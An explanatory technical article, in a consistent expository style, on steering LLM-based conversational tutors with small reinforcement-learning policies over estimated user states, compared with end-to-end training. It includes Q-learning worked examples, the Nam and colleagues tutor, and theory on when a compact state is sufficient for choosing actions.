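# Steering a language model with a small policy over an estimated user state, compared with end-to-end training

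## Conversation as a sequence of decisions, and where the layers divide

A conversational agent is a program that holds a dialogue with a person. Most now use a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. Many have goals that take several exchanges to reach, such as teaching a pupil to do something new, negotiating a good price, or helping a distressed person feel better. Engineers build these agents in two main ways. In a layered design, one component summarises the user in a few variables, a small trained policy picks the kind of reply, such as a question or an explanation, and a language model, usually not trained for the task, writes the words. In end-to-end training, engineers adjust the language model's weights so that it produces whole replies directly from the conversation. Both approaches treat a conversation as a series of decisions whose effects may appear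 only later, and both use terms from reinforcement learning.

### One exchange and its terms

A pupil is working on an average-speed problem in which a car drives 60 kilometres at 30 km/h and returns along the same road at 60 km/h. The pupil writes, "I'm stuck, what's the answer?" If the tutor replies that the answer is 40 km/h, the pupil is pleased and copies the number down, but cannot do the next problem of the same kind. The tutor could instead ask what the pupil would work out first. This may irritate the pupil and doesn't solve the problem yet, but it leaves the pupil a chance to find the method.

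Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, introduce their layered mathematics tutor with a similar case. If a tutor expects no further exchange, giving the solution looks like the best reply, yet it makes the pupil less likely to solve the problem alone. Researchers on learning call the trade-off between leaving a pupil struggling and doing the work for them the assistance dilemma, a name that Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, take from Koedinger and Aleven (2007). Language models tend to give the answer, which Macina and colleagues attribute to how they are trained. The text that models learn from is full of questions followed immediately by answers, and later tuning on human preferences scores one reply at a time, so a question that only helps several exchanges later gets no credit.

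A *turn* here means one reply from the agent together with the user's response to it. A *reward* is a number that scores a turn by a standard the designer has chosen. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a conversation, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less. For a conversation of N turns with rewards R₁ to R_N, Nam and colleagues write the return as

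γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … + γᴺR_N

Their tutor earns +1 on the turn in which the pupil solves the problem, −1 if twenty turns pass without a solution, and 0 on every other turn. With an illustrative γ of 0.9, a solution on the fourth turn gives a return of about 0.66 and a solution on the tenth gives about 0.35, so discounting favours quicker solutions. Another way to favour them is to subtract a small amount, for example 0.1, for each turn that ends with the goal unmet, as Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) do in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*.

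A *policy* is the rule that chooses the agent's next action from the information available to it. It may always give the same action for the same input, or assign probabilities to several actions and draw one. *Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods that adjust a policy to raise its expected return. Unlike imitation, it does not need data containing the right reply at every turn, because the rewards indicate which choices led to good outcomes. Many of these methods estimate a *Q-value*, the expected return from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. In the pupil's case, the question can have a higher Q-value than the answer even though neither brings an immediate reward for style or politeness.

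Whether it has a higher value depends on what the reward measures. If the reward depends only on whether the pupil's stated answer matches the solution, a pupil who copied 40 km/h gets the same credit for the answer as one who worked it out. Under the formula above, copying on the first turn would even score best, at 0.9. Macina and colleagues therefore base their reward on the simulated pupil's attempt at a new variant of the problem after the conversation, with all of the tutor's words masked. Reinforcement learning can train a policy toward a long-term goal, but the designer still has to define that goal correctly.

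### What the agent cannot observe

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, earlier events don't help predict what comes next.

A conversation fits this model badly if the state has to include the user's condition. "I'm stuck" is on the screen, but the reason is not. The pupil may never have learned that average speed is total distance divided by total time, or may know the rule and have lost the thread in the arithmetic. Boredom would produce the same message. A *partially observable* Markov decision process allows for this. The true state stays hidden, and the agent receives only observations that depend on it, such as the words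 the pupil types. In place of the state the agent can keep a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible hidden states. After an action a and a new observation o′, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one b′:

b′(s′) = η · P(o′ | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum predicts how the action may have changed the hidden state. The term before the sum weighs each possible state by how well that state explains the observation, and η rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

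Some invented numbers illustrate both parts. Suppose the pupil is equally likely to lack the rule or know it. The tutor asks how to begin, and the pupil proposes adding 30 and 60 and halving the result. Suppose a pupil who lacks the rule would say this 70% of the time and a pupil who knows it 10% of the time. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.35 and 0.05, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a probability of 0.875 that the rule is missing. The tutor then explains the rule, and suppose such explanations succeed 60% of the time. Before the pupil replies, the probability that the rule is missing falls to 0.875 × 0.4, or 0.35. The question changed only the tutor's belief, whereas the explanation was meant to change the pupil. Macina and colleagues describe tutoring actions as both diagnosing the pupil's state and altering it. A question can therefore be worth asking even when that turn earns no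 reward, because a sharper belief improves later choices.

The model came to dialogue research from speech technology. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, credit Levin and Pieraccini with first treating dialogue management as a Markov decision process, and believe that Roy and colleagues in 2000 and Zhang and colleagues in 2001 were the first to use the partially observable version. Williams and Young developed it in a 2007 paper, *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes for Spoken Dialog Systems*, on which much later work draws. Their hidden state has three parts: the user's goal, the intent of the last utterance and the relevant history of the dialogue. The main source of uncertainty at the time was speech recognition, which got 15% to 30% of words wrong in cars and public places. Typed text and modern language models have largely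 removed that source, but in tutoring or counselling, what the person knows, feels or intends is still hidden.

Some recent work drops the hidden state from the formal model. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as all previous utterances, which the tutor can read in full. A year later, Macina and colleagues added a hidden cognitive state, made up of prior knowledge and misconceptions, to the model for the same kind of tutor. During training the difference is smaller than it seems, because the pupil in both cases is a language model with fixed weights, and its next response depends only on its input text and random sampling. A child's response also depends on things no transcript contains, such as yesterday's lesson and last night's sleep.

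### Two compressions that are easy to confuse

Real dialogue has too many possibilities for exact calculation with beliefs. According to Young and colleagues, even a moderately sized system can have more than 10¹⁰ states, and as many actions and observations. Researchers in their field therefore used a "summary space". The system tracked its belief in full detail, but the policy typically received only 5 to 25 features, mostly picked by hand. The policy then chose among perhaps 20 to 30 summary actions, such as "confirm the type of food", and a separate rule filled in the details.

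Summary space compresses both what the policy sees and what it chooses. A conversation of any length becomes a *user state*, the system's estimate of the person's condition at one turn. The possible replies become a short list of *high-level actions*, decisions about what the next reply should do, made before the wording is chosen. It helps to keep these two compressions separate, as general theory already does. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers state abstraction, action abstraction and their combination in separate parts, and *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning with several levels of decision, also distinguishes state abstraction from action abstraction.

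Teaching policies and models of the learner's state are also separate in practice. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, coded 88 studies of tutoring with language models. They found an explicit teaching policy in 62 and an explicit model of the learner's state in only 20, so at least 42 had a policy without a learner model. Of the 20 that modeled the learner's state, 14 used it to shape a later action and six did not.

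Compressing the conversation into a user state keeps the policy small however long the conversation grows, but two conversations that call for different actions may be reduced to the same state, which is called aliasing. The Markov assumption may then fail too, because the state omits history that still matters. Young and colleagues warn that summary features like these introduce errors into the policy. Older summary features often included the probability of the leading hypotheses, whereas the user state in a present-day layered design may be a single estimate with no indication of how uncertain it is.

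Choosing a kind of reply instead of its exact wording makes learning easier, partly because far fewer decisions share the credit for one outcome, but it hides differences between replies of the same kind. "What would you work out first?" and "Could it be 120 divided by 3?" are both questions, but the second nearly gives away the answer. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, quantify this loss as the variance in expected return among replies with the same label, averaged over situations and labels. If the variance is zero, the policy needs only to choose a label. If it is large, a policy over labels can't select the better wording, which then depends on luck or the skill of whatever writes the reply.

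### Four designs

The two choices, together with the question of whether the writing model itself undergoes training, give the designs below.

| Design | Input to the policy | What the policy chooses | What writes the reply | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compressed | A user state of fixed size | A high-level action | An untrained language model | Nam and colleagues |
| Only actions compressed | The conversation so far | A high-level action | An untrained language model | Deng and colleagues |
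| Strategy and wording trained together | The conversation and task information | A strategy label, then a reply that fits it | The same language model, trained | Ma and colleagues |
| End-to-end, neither compressed | The conversation and any task information | The whole reply, token by token | The same language model, trained | Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues; Macina and colleagues |

In the second design, Deng and colleagues train RoBERTa, a small language model, as an add-on planner. It takes the dialogue history as input and picks a strategy from a list that experts wrote in advance, with 11 strategies for bargaining, 8 for emotional support and 5 for tutoring. A fixed table turns the chosen strategy into an instruction for the larger model.

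The third design keeps the label but also trains the wording. Ma and colleagues split the probability of a reply into the probability of a strategy and the probability of the wording given that strategy, so training can credit a good strategy separately from a good sentence. During training, the component that estimates returns receives the simulated user's beliefs, desires and intentions, but the model that conducts the conversation never does.

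No row in the table describes a policy that compresses its input but not its output. Such a policy would have to write sentences about a conversation it received only as a few numbers. Some tutoring systems add a diagnosis of the learner to the language model's prompt, but the model normally still receives the conversation.

### The same turn in the first and the last design

When the stuck pupil's message reaches a layered tutor, the *state extractor* converts the conversation so far into the user state. In Nam and colleagues' tutor, this is a list of 25 numbers, which record such things as whether the pupil is explicitly asking a question. The *high-level policy* takes the list and returns one of four actions: instruct, encourage, refocus or ask a question. The *generator*, the language model that writes the reply, receives the action and the conversation. If the action is "ask a question",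 it might write "What do you need to know before you can find an average speed?" When the pupil responds, the extractor computes a new list and the cycle repeats.

The generator normally receives the full conversation, as it does in the design of Deng and colleagues, so the compression limits the choice of action but not the wording. A second pupil, stuck on percentages, might produce the same 25 numbers and would then get the same action, but the reply would still be about percentages. If the first pupil had mentioned halving 90, the generator could build its question around that remark even though no number recorded it. It could not use the remark as a reason to give an explanation instead, unless it departed from its instruction.

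One exception is *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019), in which a network learns its own action codes from data and the decoder writes from the code alone. The code must therefore carry everything specific to the moment. It combines several variables with several values each, and three variables of ten values give a thousand possible actions. If the code were just one of four hand-written labels, the decoder would have almost no information about cars or percentages.

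An end-to-end tutor has no extractor and no list of actions. The model that Macina and colleagues train receives the problem and the conversation, but not the reference solution. It first generates reasoning text, which the software removes before the pupil sees anything, and then generates the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It has no separate step for deciding whether to ask a question. Any estimate of what the pupil knows is implicit in the network's internal activity, or perhaps appears in the reasoning text.

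The two approaches also assign credit differently. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues give their tutor one score for a whole conversation. Their method runs eight simulated conversations on the same problem, compares each score with the others in the group, and makes every tutor token in a conversation more or less likely according to the result. It applies no discount, so a well-judged question on the second turn receives the same credit as an idle remark on the sixth. The method can distinguish the two only by comparing many conversations.

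## A complete example: a mathematics tutor steered by 25 numbers

Nam and colleagues' mathematics tutor is the most complete published case of a layered design. Their July 2025 preprint includes the main prompts, the full list of features and the training settings, so another team could rebuild most of it. Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet fills almost every role. It writes the training conversations, turns them into user states, labels the tutor's actions, writes the tutor's replies and plays the pupil in the tests. Only the small policy learns from rewards, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

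### One problem, 3,000 conversations

The training data are 3,000 synthetic conversations about a single average-speed problem at the level of the SAT, an American university admission test. Notes in one of the prompts show that the problem involves covering the same distance d twice, at speeds of 30 and 50. The total distance is 2d and the total time is d/30 + d/50, so the average speed is 37.5, not the simple mean of 40.

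Claude wrote each conversation in one go, playing both tutor and pupil. Its prompt described a sixth-grader who is weak at mathematics, loses interest easily and makes a particular mistake. The tutor had to find out what the pupil already knew, correct mistakes without giving the solution, and keep the pupil on the subject. To make the conversations more lifelike, the researchers included sample dialogues in the prompt from CoMTA, Khan Academy's collection of 188 dialogues between human students and an AI tutor.

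About three quarters of the synthetic conversations ended with a correct answer. That figure is little evidence of how well the tutor's part would work with other pupils, because a single model wrote both sides and was prompted to end the dialogue when the pupil answered correctly.

From here on, Nam and colleagues treat the conversations as a fixed record, so the task is offline reinforcement learning. The algorithm learns only from these conversations and can't try out a half-trained policy on a pupil. They consider this the natural setting for building a tutor, since a developer often starts with records of earlier tutoring. Such records contain mediocre teaching as well as good, so Nam and colleagues don't simply train the policy to imitate the recorded tutor.

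### From a conversation to a list of numbers

After each message from the pupil, the state extractor puts a list of questions about the conversation to Claude and converts the answers into numbers. Most answers are yes or no, coded as 1 or 0. Suppose the message "I'm stuck, what's the answer?" arrives on the fourth turn, after the tutor has asked two questions. Eight of the 25 values might then look like this:

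| What the feature records | Possible value |
|---|---|
| Whether the pupil explicitly asks the tutor something | 1 |
| Whether the pupil describes which part causes the difficulty | 0 |
| Whether the pupil expresses frustration | 1 |
| Whether the pupil has written down an equation | 0 |
| Whether the pupil made a mistake in this turn | 0 |
| Whether the tutor has already tried to win back the pupil's attention | 0 |
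| How many questions the tutor has asked so far | 2 |
| The number of the current turn | 4 |

Another reader of the same message might put frustration at 0. For mistakes, the extractor takes the majority answer to three versions of the question. One version includes typical wrong answers to the problem and another includes correct solutions, so this feature needs new examples for every new problem. Two more values come from classifiers for classroom talk that Wang and Demszky published in 2024. One measures how dense the mathematical language is, and the other measures how much reasoning the pupil offers.

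The counts add a little history to a state that would otherwise mainly describe the latest exchange. The policy can also use the turn number to account for how close the conversation is to its limit of twenty turns. This matters because a question asked on turn 19 has much less time to be useful than the same question on turn 5.

Nam and colleagues call these 25 numbers a representation of the student's latent state. A latent quantity is a hidden one, such as whether the student understands why the two speeds can't simply be averaged. That description is too strong, because nearly all the features are hand-written questions about visible behaviour. Several describe the tutor, including whether it has just asked something and how often it has done so, and the turn number describes neither the tutor nor the student. Frustration and lack of confidence come closest to an inner condition, but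 even those questions are about what the student expresses.

Adak and colleagues count a system as modelling the learner if it explicitly estimates knowledge, misconceptions, profile, goals or affect. The 25 features include some information about affect. They also indicate whether the pupil is talking about their mathematical background and whether the pupil made a mistake, but not what the background or the mistake is. The policy can therefore react to a pupil who is wrong, lost or bored, but it can't choose an explanation to address a specific misconception, such as the belief that speeds can be averaged in the same way as prices.

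### Labelling the actions and scoring the outcomes

The recorded conversations include the tutor's words but not its actions, so Claude also labels each of the tutor's turns with one of the four high-level actions. Nam and colleagues adapted these actions from strategies that Wang and colleagues compiled for human tutors, and added refocusing to suit their simulated pupil, which is easily distracted.

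Each turn gets one label, even if the tutor both praises the pupil and asks a question. The labelling prompt describes the questioning category as assessing the pupil's background knowledge, which is narrower than asking a question. A tutor may ask "What is 150 divided by 5?" to move the arithmetic along, and a labeller could reasonably classify that as teaching.

To compute the reward, a language model extracts the pupil's most likely answer from each message, and the software compares it with the solution. A match ends the conversation. If the pupil gives the right number but sounds confused about it, the reward is 0 instead of +1.

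Each turn then becomes a record of the state, the action, the reward that followed and the next state. The preprint's notation gives a state the same index as the tutor turn just before it. Because the policy has to learn what to do next, anyone rebuilding the tutor needs to pair each state with the tutor turn that follows it.

### Estimating what an action will be worth later

The algorithm has to work out from these records which action is best in each state. It does so by estimating Q-values. For a record with state s, action a, reward r and next state s′, the estimate Q(s, a) should come close to a target:

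target = r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The second term is the value of the best action in the next state, discounted by γ, which is 0.9 here. If the conversation has ended, there is no next state and the target is just the reward. Training adjusts the estimates to reduce the squared difference between target and estimate, summed over all records:

Σ [r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]²

This can favour a question over an explanation, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in some state an explanation leads to a correct answer 40% of the time, and that otherwise the pupil gives up and the conversation ends in failure. The value of "instruct" is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1), or −0.2. Asking a question brings no immediate reward, but the pupil's answer reveals where the difficulty lies, and an explanation aimed at that difficulty works 75% of the time. The next state is worth 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5,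 so the value of "ask" is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, and the policy should choose it.

If the immediate explanation worked 60% of the time, its value would be 0.2. A tutor that considered only the current turn's reward would then explain, because a question earns 0. But the question would still have the higher Q-value. Explaining at once becomes the better choice only when it works more than 72.5% of the time, because the question's remaining advantage then no longer makes up for the lost turn.

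The algorithm has to compute the 0.45 over repeated passes through the data, because no single record contains it. The first pass estimates the values of actions on final turns, where the rewards are. The second uses those values as targets for the turns before, and so on back towards the opening. In the version called fitted Q-iteration, each pass computes new targets for every record and fits a new model to them. Nam and colleagues use 50 passes, and their model is a collection of 25 randomised decision trees that take the user state and a code for the action as input. The policy then takes the action with the highest estimated value.

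### Why the final tutor uses a pessimistic version

The maximum in the target causes problems when data are sparse, as they are here. Twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations, even without any counts or turn numbers. The data set has at most 60,000 turns, so the algorithm must estimate the value of most actions in most states from similar cases. Some estimates will be too high, and taking the maximum tends to select those.

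Suppose the estimates in one state are −0.2 for "instruct", 0.45 for "ask", 0.1 for "encourage" and 0.6 for "refocus", and that the recorded tutor never tried refocusing there. No data supports the 0.6, but the policy would refocus because that estimate is the highest. The error would also spread to earlier turns, since a turn that led to this state would get a target of 0.54 instead of about 0.41. If the policy could practise on pupils, refocusing would fail and the estimate would drop, but an offline algorithm has only the recorded data to learn from.

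Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, addresses this by adding a penalty to the training loss. For each recorded state and action, the penalty is

α · [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)]

The first term in the brackets is a soft version of the maximum over all four actions. Reducing the penalty pushes every estimate down through this term, with the strongest push on the highest estimates, while the second term pushes the recorded action's estimate up. In the example, if the recorded action is "ask", the downward push splits into about 34% on "refocus", 30% on "ask", 21% on "encourage" and 15% on "instruct". "Ask" also gets an upward push equal to 100% of that total, so its estimate rises overall, while the unsupported estimate for "refocus" falls. The loss still includes the squared error, so a recorded action that led to failure still gets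 a low estimate.

The expression in brackets is also the standard behavioural cloning loss, if we treat the Q-values as scores for predicting what the recorded tutor did. The algorithm therefore comes close to imitation when the weight α is very large, and it is ordinary Q-learning when α is zero. Nam and colleagues set α to 4 and trained for a million updates of 32 records each. They got worse results with batch-constrained Q-learning, another cautious method.

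### From the chosen action to a reply

The generator's prompt contains the conversation, the chosen action, and five examples of that action, which the software draws at random from tutor turns with the same label. It also includes an instruction to reply concisely to the pupil's last message in the manner of the chosen action. Nam and colleagues show two replies to the same conversation. With "encourage", Claude congratulates the pupil on finding the key information. With "ask a question", it asks whether the pupil has worked on similar problems before.

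### Adding conversations in which another action looked better

A policy can learn little about actions that the recorded tutor seldom took, so Nam and colleagues generated a second batch of conversations to try some of them. They first ran fitted Q-iteration on the original data and trained a cloning policy to imitate the baseline tutor. For each recorded state, they then computed the gap between the highest Q-value and the Q-value of the action the cloning policy would take. In the invented case above, if the cloning policy would explain, the gap is 0.45 − (−0.2), or 0.65.

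The software used the 500 cases with the largest gaps as starting points. For each case, it found a recorded conversation with the same state, had the tutor take the more promising action at that point, and had Claude write the rest of the dialogue. Claude wrote five continuations per case, producing 2,500 new conversations.

This search should be optimistic about actions whose estimates are high but poorly supported. They are good candidates for an experiment, though the final policy should avoid them when teaching a pupil. Conservative Q-learning would lower those estimates, so Nam and colleagues used ordinary Q-learning for the search and conservative Q-learning for the tutor.

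The success rate in the data rose from 74.64% for the original 3,000 conversations to 82.83% for all 5,500, which means the added conversations succeeded about 93% of the time. Nam and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the first set of Q-values already improved on the baseline tutor. They may be right, but the prompt for the continuations told Claude to keep writing until the pupil solved the problem and reminded it that the total distance is 2d. Either could have raised the success rate, whatever action the tutor took at the branching point. A fairer test, which the preprint does not include, would continue the same 500 conversations with the same prompt but the baseline's own action.

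The new data also broadened the coverage. The number of distinct states and actions, as a share of all turns, rose from 38.53% to 39.35%. Because the data set had almost doubled, that number roughly doubled too. Each new conversation still tests only one changed decision, because the default model wrote everything after it.

### Results on the training problem

In the tests, one copy of Claude played the tutor and another played the pupil, again an easily distracted sixth-grader who made one of ten typical mistakes. This is harder than the setup that produced the training data, because the tutor no longer writes the pupil's lines. Each tutor held 300 conversations about the average-speed problem, and its score was the share of them in which the pupil reached the correct answer within twenty turns.

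There were seven tutors. One was Claude with a tutoring prompt and no separate policy. The other six used cloning, fitted Q-iteration or conservative Q-learning, each trained once on the original data and once on the enlarged set. Nam and colleagues present these results as a bar chart, and the directions are clear:

| Policy | Trained on the original 3,000 | Trained on all 5,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Worse than prompting | Better than prompting |
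| Fitted Q-iteration | Better than prompting | Better than prompting |
| Conservative Q-learning | Better still | Best of all seven |

The policy cloned from the original data did poorly, although a prompted Claude produced those conversations and a policy that imitates them should do about as well. Nam and colleagues suspect that the shortfall comes from information lost in the 25 numbers (aliasing). The cloned policy also always picks the most frequent action in a given state. If the original tutor asked a question in 60% of the cases that share a state and explained in the other 40%, the clone asks every time. The prompted tutor can vary its approach and use the whole conversation.

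Conservative Q-learning used the same 25 numbers and still beat prompting, so on this problem the better choice of actions outweighed any harm from the compression. It is harder to tell how much of the advantage over prompting came from the policy, because the two kinds of tutor also had different prompts. Only the layered tutors received examples, five with every turn, and only the prompted tutor was told not to give the solution explicitly. A layered tutor told to instruct could therefore state the answer for the pupil to copy. Nam and colleagues report how often pupils reached the answer but not how often the tutor had revealed it.

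The comparisons among the six layered tutors don't have this problem, because the tutors share the same extractor, prompt and generator and differ only in the policy. On the same data, both forms of Q-learning did better than cloning, which is good evidence that learning from outcomes gave a benefit beyond imitation, at least with this simulated pupil.

### Seven new problems

A policy that never sees the text of a problem might also work on other problems, because it makes sense to bring a distracted pupil back to the problem whether it is about average speed or the price of lemons. Nam and colleagues tested this on seven word problems from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school mathematics questions. One asks when a lemon tree will start to earn money, and another asks how much water is left in a mixture of two drinks. Each tutor again held 300 conversations per problem.

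| Tutor | Average success | Standard deviation across the seven problems |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning on the 2,500 added conversations only | 36.23% | 20.80 |
| Conservative Q-learning on all 5,500 | about 27% | 17.35 |
| Prompting | 26.90% | 22.78 |

The tutor that had come first on the training problem now did about as well as prompting. It did better on some problems but not consistently, and Nam and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't yet learn a strategy that carries over to other problems.

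Nam and colleagues offer two explanations. The training data may cover too few kinds of situation, in which case conversations about more problems would help. Or the states may develop differently from problem to problem. The policy can transfer only if pupils with the same 25 numbers also tend to reach the same next state after the same action, whichever problem they are working on. A tutor's explanation that resolves an average-speed problem may complete only the first of four steps in a problem about downloads and restarts, and a Q-value learned on the first problem would then be wrong for the second. The researchers propose training on a small set of problems and testing on others to distinguish the two explanations. If the states do develop differently, each problem would need its own policy, which would remove much of the appeal of a small general one.

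Nam and colleagues were surprised that the cloning policy led. With only seven problems, which varied widely, each average is uncertain by roughly seven to nine points, so a gap of nine points is suggestive at best. On the two problems where cloning did especially well, it chose "instruct" far more often than conservative Q-learning, which spread its choices more evenly over the four actions. This could plausibly explain the lead, but they warn that so much instruction may be poor teaching. Their reward doesn't measure this because it depends only on the pupil's answer.

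### The later version and the missing comparisons

A later version, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors*, appeared in December 2025 at a workshop on multi-turn interactions at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The method is broadly the same, with a low-dimensional student state and a policy over high-level actions. According to the abstract, it improved on prompting by 50% in simulated tutoring on GSM8K, the dataset on which the July tutor had gained almost nothing.

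That would be a large change, but interpreting it requires details that aren't in the abstract. If the 50% is a relative gain and prompting still succeeded 26.9% of the time, the new tutor's rate would be about 40%. The reported gain shows that the layered design can beat prompting on more than a single average-speed question. More importantly, it doesn't show whether one policy can work on problems it wasn't trained on, because a policy trained on GSM8K problems could improve on them without any transfer from one problem to another.

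Neither version shows how the layered tutor compares with end-to-end training. Nam and colleagues argue that their design needs fewer resources, and its policy does train without a graphics processor. But the July preprint has no end-to-end tutor among its baselines, and the December abstract compares outcomes only with prompting. The July tests also involved no human pupils. Adak and colleagues hold that claims about learning require real learners. By that standard, these results measure only how often one copy of Claude can lead another to a correct numerical answer.

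## Building and testing the user state

Nam and colleagues picked their 25 features by hand, then suspected that the list left out information the policy needed. Control theory defines exactly when a summary of the past is good enough to act on, and it sets an upper limit on how much worse a policy can perform when the summary falls short. Designers can use both results to decide what to test, but not to choose the features.

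### When the rest of the history adds nothing

Call the conversation so far h, the user state computed from it z, and the next high-level action a. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, set two conditions:

E[reward | h, a] = E[reward | z, a]

P(next z | h, a) = P(next z | z, a)

The reward condition means that someone who knows only the state and the action can predict the next reward as well as someone who has read the whole conversation. The next-state condition requires the same for predicting the next state. If both hold for every history and action, the best policy over states earns as much as the best policy over full conversations.

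Neither condition is enough alone. A state that always has the same value predicts its own next value perfectly but doesn't help predict whether the pupil is about to solve the problem. A state that records only whether the pupil is about to answer may predict this turn's reward without helping to predict the pupil's state two turns later.

The belief given by Bayes' rule meets both conditions, but computing it requires a full model of how the hidden state changes and how it affects what people write. Nobody has such a model for a child learning about speed. *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) gives an easier check. If the software can update the state from its old value, the action and the new message, then the state only has to predict the reward and the next message. This check is stricter than control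 requires, because a tutor's state would have to predict the pupil's wording as well as the mathematics.

A small state can pass the exact test. In the 2022 version of their work, Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues describe a machine whose wear is hidden from its owner, who decides whether to run it or pay for an inspection. The machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then are sufficient for that decision. Similarly, the result of the last check question and the number of turns since could be sufficient for a tutor, but only if nothing else the pupil wrote was informative.

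### Why good prediction may not help the policy

A user state can predict recorded conversations well but omit the information needed to choose an action. Suppose two groups of pupils each have a 30% chance of getting the next question right. One group doesn't know the rule for average speed, and the other knows it but rushes the arithmetic. An explanation raises the chance to 70% for the first group only, and a reminder to check the working does the same for the second group only. If the recorded tutor nearly always just asked another question, a state that merges the two groups predicts the records almost perfectly. Its predictions fail only for the actions the tutor rarely took, so the conditions must hold for every action.

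The opposite fault is a detailed description that does not help with control. Subramanian and colleagues describe a state with two parts, one of which affects neither the reward nor the other part. A policy can ignore that part without losing any reward. For example, a system might track a pupil's favourite football team perfectly, and the generator might even use it to write a better word problem. But it would not help the policy choose between asking and explaining, and it would add to the situations the policy has to learn about.

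The standard may also be stricter than a particular task requires. For example, if explaining were always the best action, the policy would not need a user state.

When a state fails the standard, ordinary learning methods may still work, but their results are harder to trust. Sinha and Mahajan show that Q-learning still converges under the usual conditions, but to values that depend on which policy collected the data. For example, if the recorded tutor explained mainly to pupils who had revealed a gap in some way the state omits, explaining will look effective for every pupil with that state, including those it won't help.

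### What an approximate state can cost

Real states meet the conditions only roughly. Let ε be the largest error in the expected reward over all histories and actions. Let δ be the largest error in the next-state probabilities, measured by adding up the differences over all possible next states. The return that a policy computed from such a state can lose, compared with the best policy over full conversations, then has this limit:

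lost return ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) · [ε + γ · δ · ρ]

Here ρ is half the difference in estimated value between the best state and the worst. Take a tutor with γ = 0.9 and values between −1 and +1, so that ρ is at most 1. Suppose its reward predictions are off by at most 0.02, and at most five percentage points of probability fall on the wrong next state, which makes δ 0.1. The limit on the loss is then 20 × (0.02 + 0.09), or 2.2. No policy in this setting can lose more than 2, so the guarantee adds no information. To guarantee a loss below 0.2, even with perfect reward predictions, the tutor would need next-state probabilities accurate to about half a percentage point.

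This is a worst case, and a real policy may lose far less. The formula is more useful for showing what makes a poor state lead to large losses. With γ = 0.5, the same errors would give a limit of only 0.28, because they have fewer turns to build up over. For a conversation with a fixed number of turns, Subramanian and colleagues prove a version that adds up the errors over the remaining turns. Average accuracy on a test set can't replace ε or δ, because both cover every history and action, including the rarest.

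### Four ways to build a state

Designers can build the user state in four main ways. The entries below show how each might describe the pupil stuck on the average-speed problem, except the third, which describes a counselling client.

| Construction | What the state might contain | Expresses uncertainty? | Predicts the effect of an action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to fixed questions | Asks for the answer: yes. Has written an equation: no | Usually not | Not by itself |
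| A probability per skill | Average speed: 0.40. Adding fractions: 0.85 | Yes | In the standard form, the same effect for every action |
| A belief over psychological states, with a transition model | 70% not considering change, 30% considering it | Yes | Yes |
| A learned vector or short text | 64 unnamed numbers, or "has the total distance, tried halving 90" | Depends on training | Depends on training |

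The 25 features come from fixed questions, which are the easiest method to set up. Adding a feature only takes one more question in a prompt, and anyone can read the answers. But the list doesn't describe how an action changes the answers, so the policy has to learn that from data.

### A probability for each skill

Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson published in 1994, assumes that a pupil either has or hasn't mastered each skill, and tracks the probability of mastery. It has four parameters per skill: the starting probability of mastery; the *slip* rate, the chance that a pupil who knows the skill answers wrongly; the *guess* rate, the chance that a pupil who doesn't know it answers correctly; and the *learning rate*, the chance that a pupil who doesn't know it learns it at each opportunity to practise.

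Suppose the probability of mastery is 0.4, the slip rate 0.1 and the guess rate 0.2. The pupil answers correctly. A pupil with the skill would do so 90% of the time and one without it 20% of the time, so Bayes' rule gives

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

The pupil may also have learned something from the exercise, so a learning rate of 0.15 raises the probability from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.7875. A second correct answer would raise it to about 0.95. If the first answer had been wrong, the probability would have dropped to about 0.08 and then risen to 0.22 after the learning step.

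This is the belief update from partially observable decision processes, with two hidden states and the large simplification that the learning rate is the same whatever the tutor does. The model can therefore help decide which skill to practise, but not whether to explain or ask a question. To use it for that choice, a designer has to estimate a separate learning rate for each high-level action, which requires records of tutors using different actions with similar pupils.

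### Tracing knowledge from dialogue

Knowledge tracing was first developed for exercises that a computer could mark, but in a conversation someone first has to decide what each remark shows. In *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues Using LLMs*, Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to label each pupil turn as correct or incorrect and to identify the skills it required from the Common Core, a set of American school standards. Most turns involved more than one skill. They then trained Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to estimate the pupil's mastery of each skill from the dialogue so far. The model's predicted chance of a correct reply is the average of these estimates.

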